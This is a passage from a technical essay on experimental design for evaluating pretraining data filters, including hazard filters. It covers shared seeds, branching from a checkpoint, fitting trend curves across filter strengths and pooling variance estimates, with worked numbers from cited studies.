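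*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses same-seed baselines to test a filter that keeps the documents whose word frequencies best match those of a set of benchmarks. The filter is meant to raise scores, the opposite of a hazard filter's purpose, but the experimental problem is the same. For models with 1.34 billion parameters trained on 70 billion tokens, keeping the best-matching 20% of documents raised the average of seven tests by 4.13 points over a random selection with the same training seed. Because some documents might have contained the benchmarks' own text, the team removed the suspicious ones, reapplied the filter and retrained. The same-seed gain was then 3.40 points.

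It is safe to conclude that most of the gain survives, even without the shared seed, because the gain is many times the seed standard deviation of 0.26 across three filtered runs. The 0.73-point drop is harder to interpret. If the baseline run was the same in both comparisons, the drop is the difference between two filtered runs, which has a standard deviation of 0.26 × √2 ≈ 0.37. The drop is therefore about twice what chance typically produces. Sharing a seed doesn't resolve this, because the two selections supply different text from the first batch onward. Kim and colleagues also found that changing the random selection of documents moved the scores about as much as changing the training seed, and matching the training seed doesn't remove that variation.

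### Branching from a shared checkpoint

Pairing works much better if two runs share most of their training. Nearly every experiment in Gao's study was a single run, so the team measured how much scores might vary by chance. They took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that had completed 90% of its 160 billion training tokens and finished its training three times, on a different set of text each time. The average scores over ten tests were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, a standard deviation of 0.1. Single tests varied more, by 0.4 points on ARC-Challenge, 0.7 on ARC-Easy and 0.9 on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge.

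The value of 0.1 underestimates the spread between complete runs. The three models have the same initial weights and the same first 144 billion tokens, so any offset from that part of training is identical in all three. They also had little chance to diverge in the last tenth of training, because the learning rate was low. It fell along a smooth curve to 10% of its peak and was already at about 12% when the runs split. By my calculation, the last tenth of the tokens accounted for only about 2% of the sum of the learning rates over the whole run.

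The warm-up study trained a 3-billion-parameter model from scratch with three seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.25 for its own ten-test average, two and a half times the earlier 0.1. With three runs on each side, a ratio that high would occur by chance about 14% of the time, so the comparison supports the argument only weakly. Gao's team compared models that differed from the first token, so the larger value is the relevant one. Their method gained 1.0 point on the ten-test average. At a standard deviation of 0.25, two single runs must differ by about 0.7 for the difference to exceed seed noise, so the result still holds, but by a much smaller margin than at 0.1.

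The same design suits filters that apply only in the annealing phase. Both branches inherit the shared checkpoint's offset, which cancels in the difference and leaves only the random variation from the last stage. At the scale of the O'Brien study, the shared part would take about 14,200 GPU hours and each branch about 1,400.

| Design for comparing two annealing filters | GPU hours | Assumed SD | Minimum detectable difference |
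|---|---|---|---|
| 5 complete runs per filter | 156,000 | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 1 shared run, 5 branches per filter | 28,400 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |

The 0.4 is Gao's value for ARC-Challenge and is probably optimistic, because Gao's last stage continued the old learning-rate schedule, while annealing resets the learning rate, which lets the branches move further apart. Scoring a few branches on the hazard test would give a better estimate.

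Branching makes every result depend on one checkpoint. A base model that had learned more biology, for instance, might respond differently to the same two annealing filters. A developer who wants to claim that one annealing filter is better in general should spread the branches over two or three independently trained base models. Branching can't help with filters that apply from the start of pretraining, because a checkpoint trained on unfiltered text has already learned what the filter is meant to keep out.

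### One curve through many strengths

Many filters have an adjustable setting, such as the classifier score above which they remove a document. Developers often train one model at each of several settings and compare the models in pairs, which ignores the other runs' evidence about the trend. Fitting a curve to the results from all the settings uses every run.

Suppose that five versions of a filter remove 0%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% of documents, with one run each, and that the hazard score falls along a straight line. With σ = 0.8, the fitted slope has a standard error of

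0.8/√((−4)² + (−2)² + 0² + 2² + 4²) = 0.8/√40 ≈ 0.13 points per percent removed.

The estimated difference between the 6% and 8% versions is twice the slope, so its standard error is 0.25, compared with 1.13 if the two runs are compared directly. Repeating only those two versions would take twenty runs of each to match the fitted line's precision. The scatter around the line can also be used to estimate σ, but with five runs and two fitted quantities, that estimate has only three degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for the difference is ±0.8 points.

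All this extra precision comes from the assumption about the shape. If the true scores were 43, 38, 36, 35 and 35, because the filter had removed nearly everything it could by the third step, the best straight line would fall by 1.9 points between the last two versions, where the true difference is zero. The error would be visible in the data here, because the scores at both ends lie above the line and the middle three lie below it, by up to 1.8 points, too much for a seed standard deviation of 0.8. A curve that levels off would fit better, but it would require estimating three quantities from five runs.

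Kim and colleagues found both a nearly straight-line trend and one that was far from straight. They kept 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the documents, ranked by their filter, and trained three seeds at each setting. On the DCLM collection, average accuracy on the seven targeted tests rose each time they kept a smaller share, but by unequal amounts. The trend was close to a straight line (a correlation of −0.997) only when they plotted accuracy against their measure of how well the remaining text matched the benchmarks' vocabulary. On FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, discarding the first 20% of documents produced 2.0 points of the 2.8-point gain, so a straight line fits poorly.

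The DCLM result suggests that the choice of horizontal axis matters as much as the choice of curve. For a hazard filter, the share of documents removed is probably the wrong axis, since the strictest settings remove mostly harmless text. The amount of hazardous text that remains, estimated from labelled documents, is more likely to give a simple curve. The correlation of −0.997 comes from five points, each averaged over three seeds, so single runs would scatter more widely.

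### Pooling the spread across variants

If several variants have the same true spread, the developer can estimate it much better by averaging their variances than by using three runs of one filter.

In Kim's results, the standard deviation of the average of the seven targeted tests ranges from 0.08 to 0.53 points across ten combinations of text collection, model size and selection method, each run with three seeds. Pooling the ten variances gives a standard deviation of 0.28. If that were the true value for every combination, 95% of three-run estimates would fall between 0.04 and 0.54, so all ten are consistent with a single common spread, even though the largest is almost seven times the smallest. A researcher who treated 0.08 as the true value would find nearly any difference significant.

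With five configurations and three runs of each, pooling the variance estimates raises the degrees of freedom for any one comparison from four to ten. This lowers the significance threshold from 2.78 to 2.23 estimated standard errors. At σ = 0.8, the minimum detectable difference between two filters chosen in advance falls from 2.5 to 2.0 points without additional training.

Pooling is wrong when the true spreads differ. On the four tests that Kim's filter didn't target, the pooled standard deviation was 0.90 points for the models with 1.34 billion parameters and 0.34 for those with 3.33 billion. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Pooling the two sizes would give about 0.68, which is too small for the smaller models and twice the right value for the larger ones. The same problem could affect a hazard test if the unfiltered baseline scores 43% and the filtered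 models score near chance, where preferences for certain answer letters can widen the spread. In that case the developer should pool the filtered variants with each other and estimate the baseline's spread separately.
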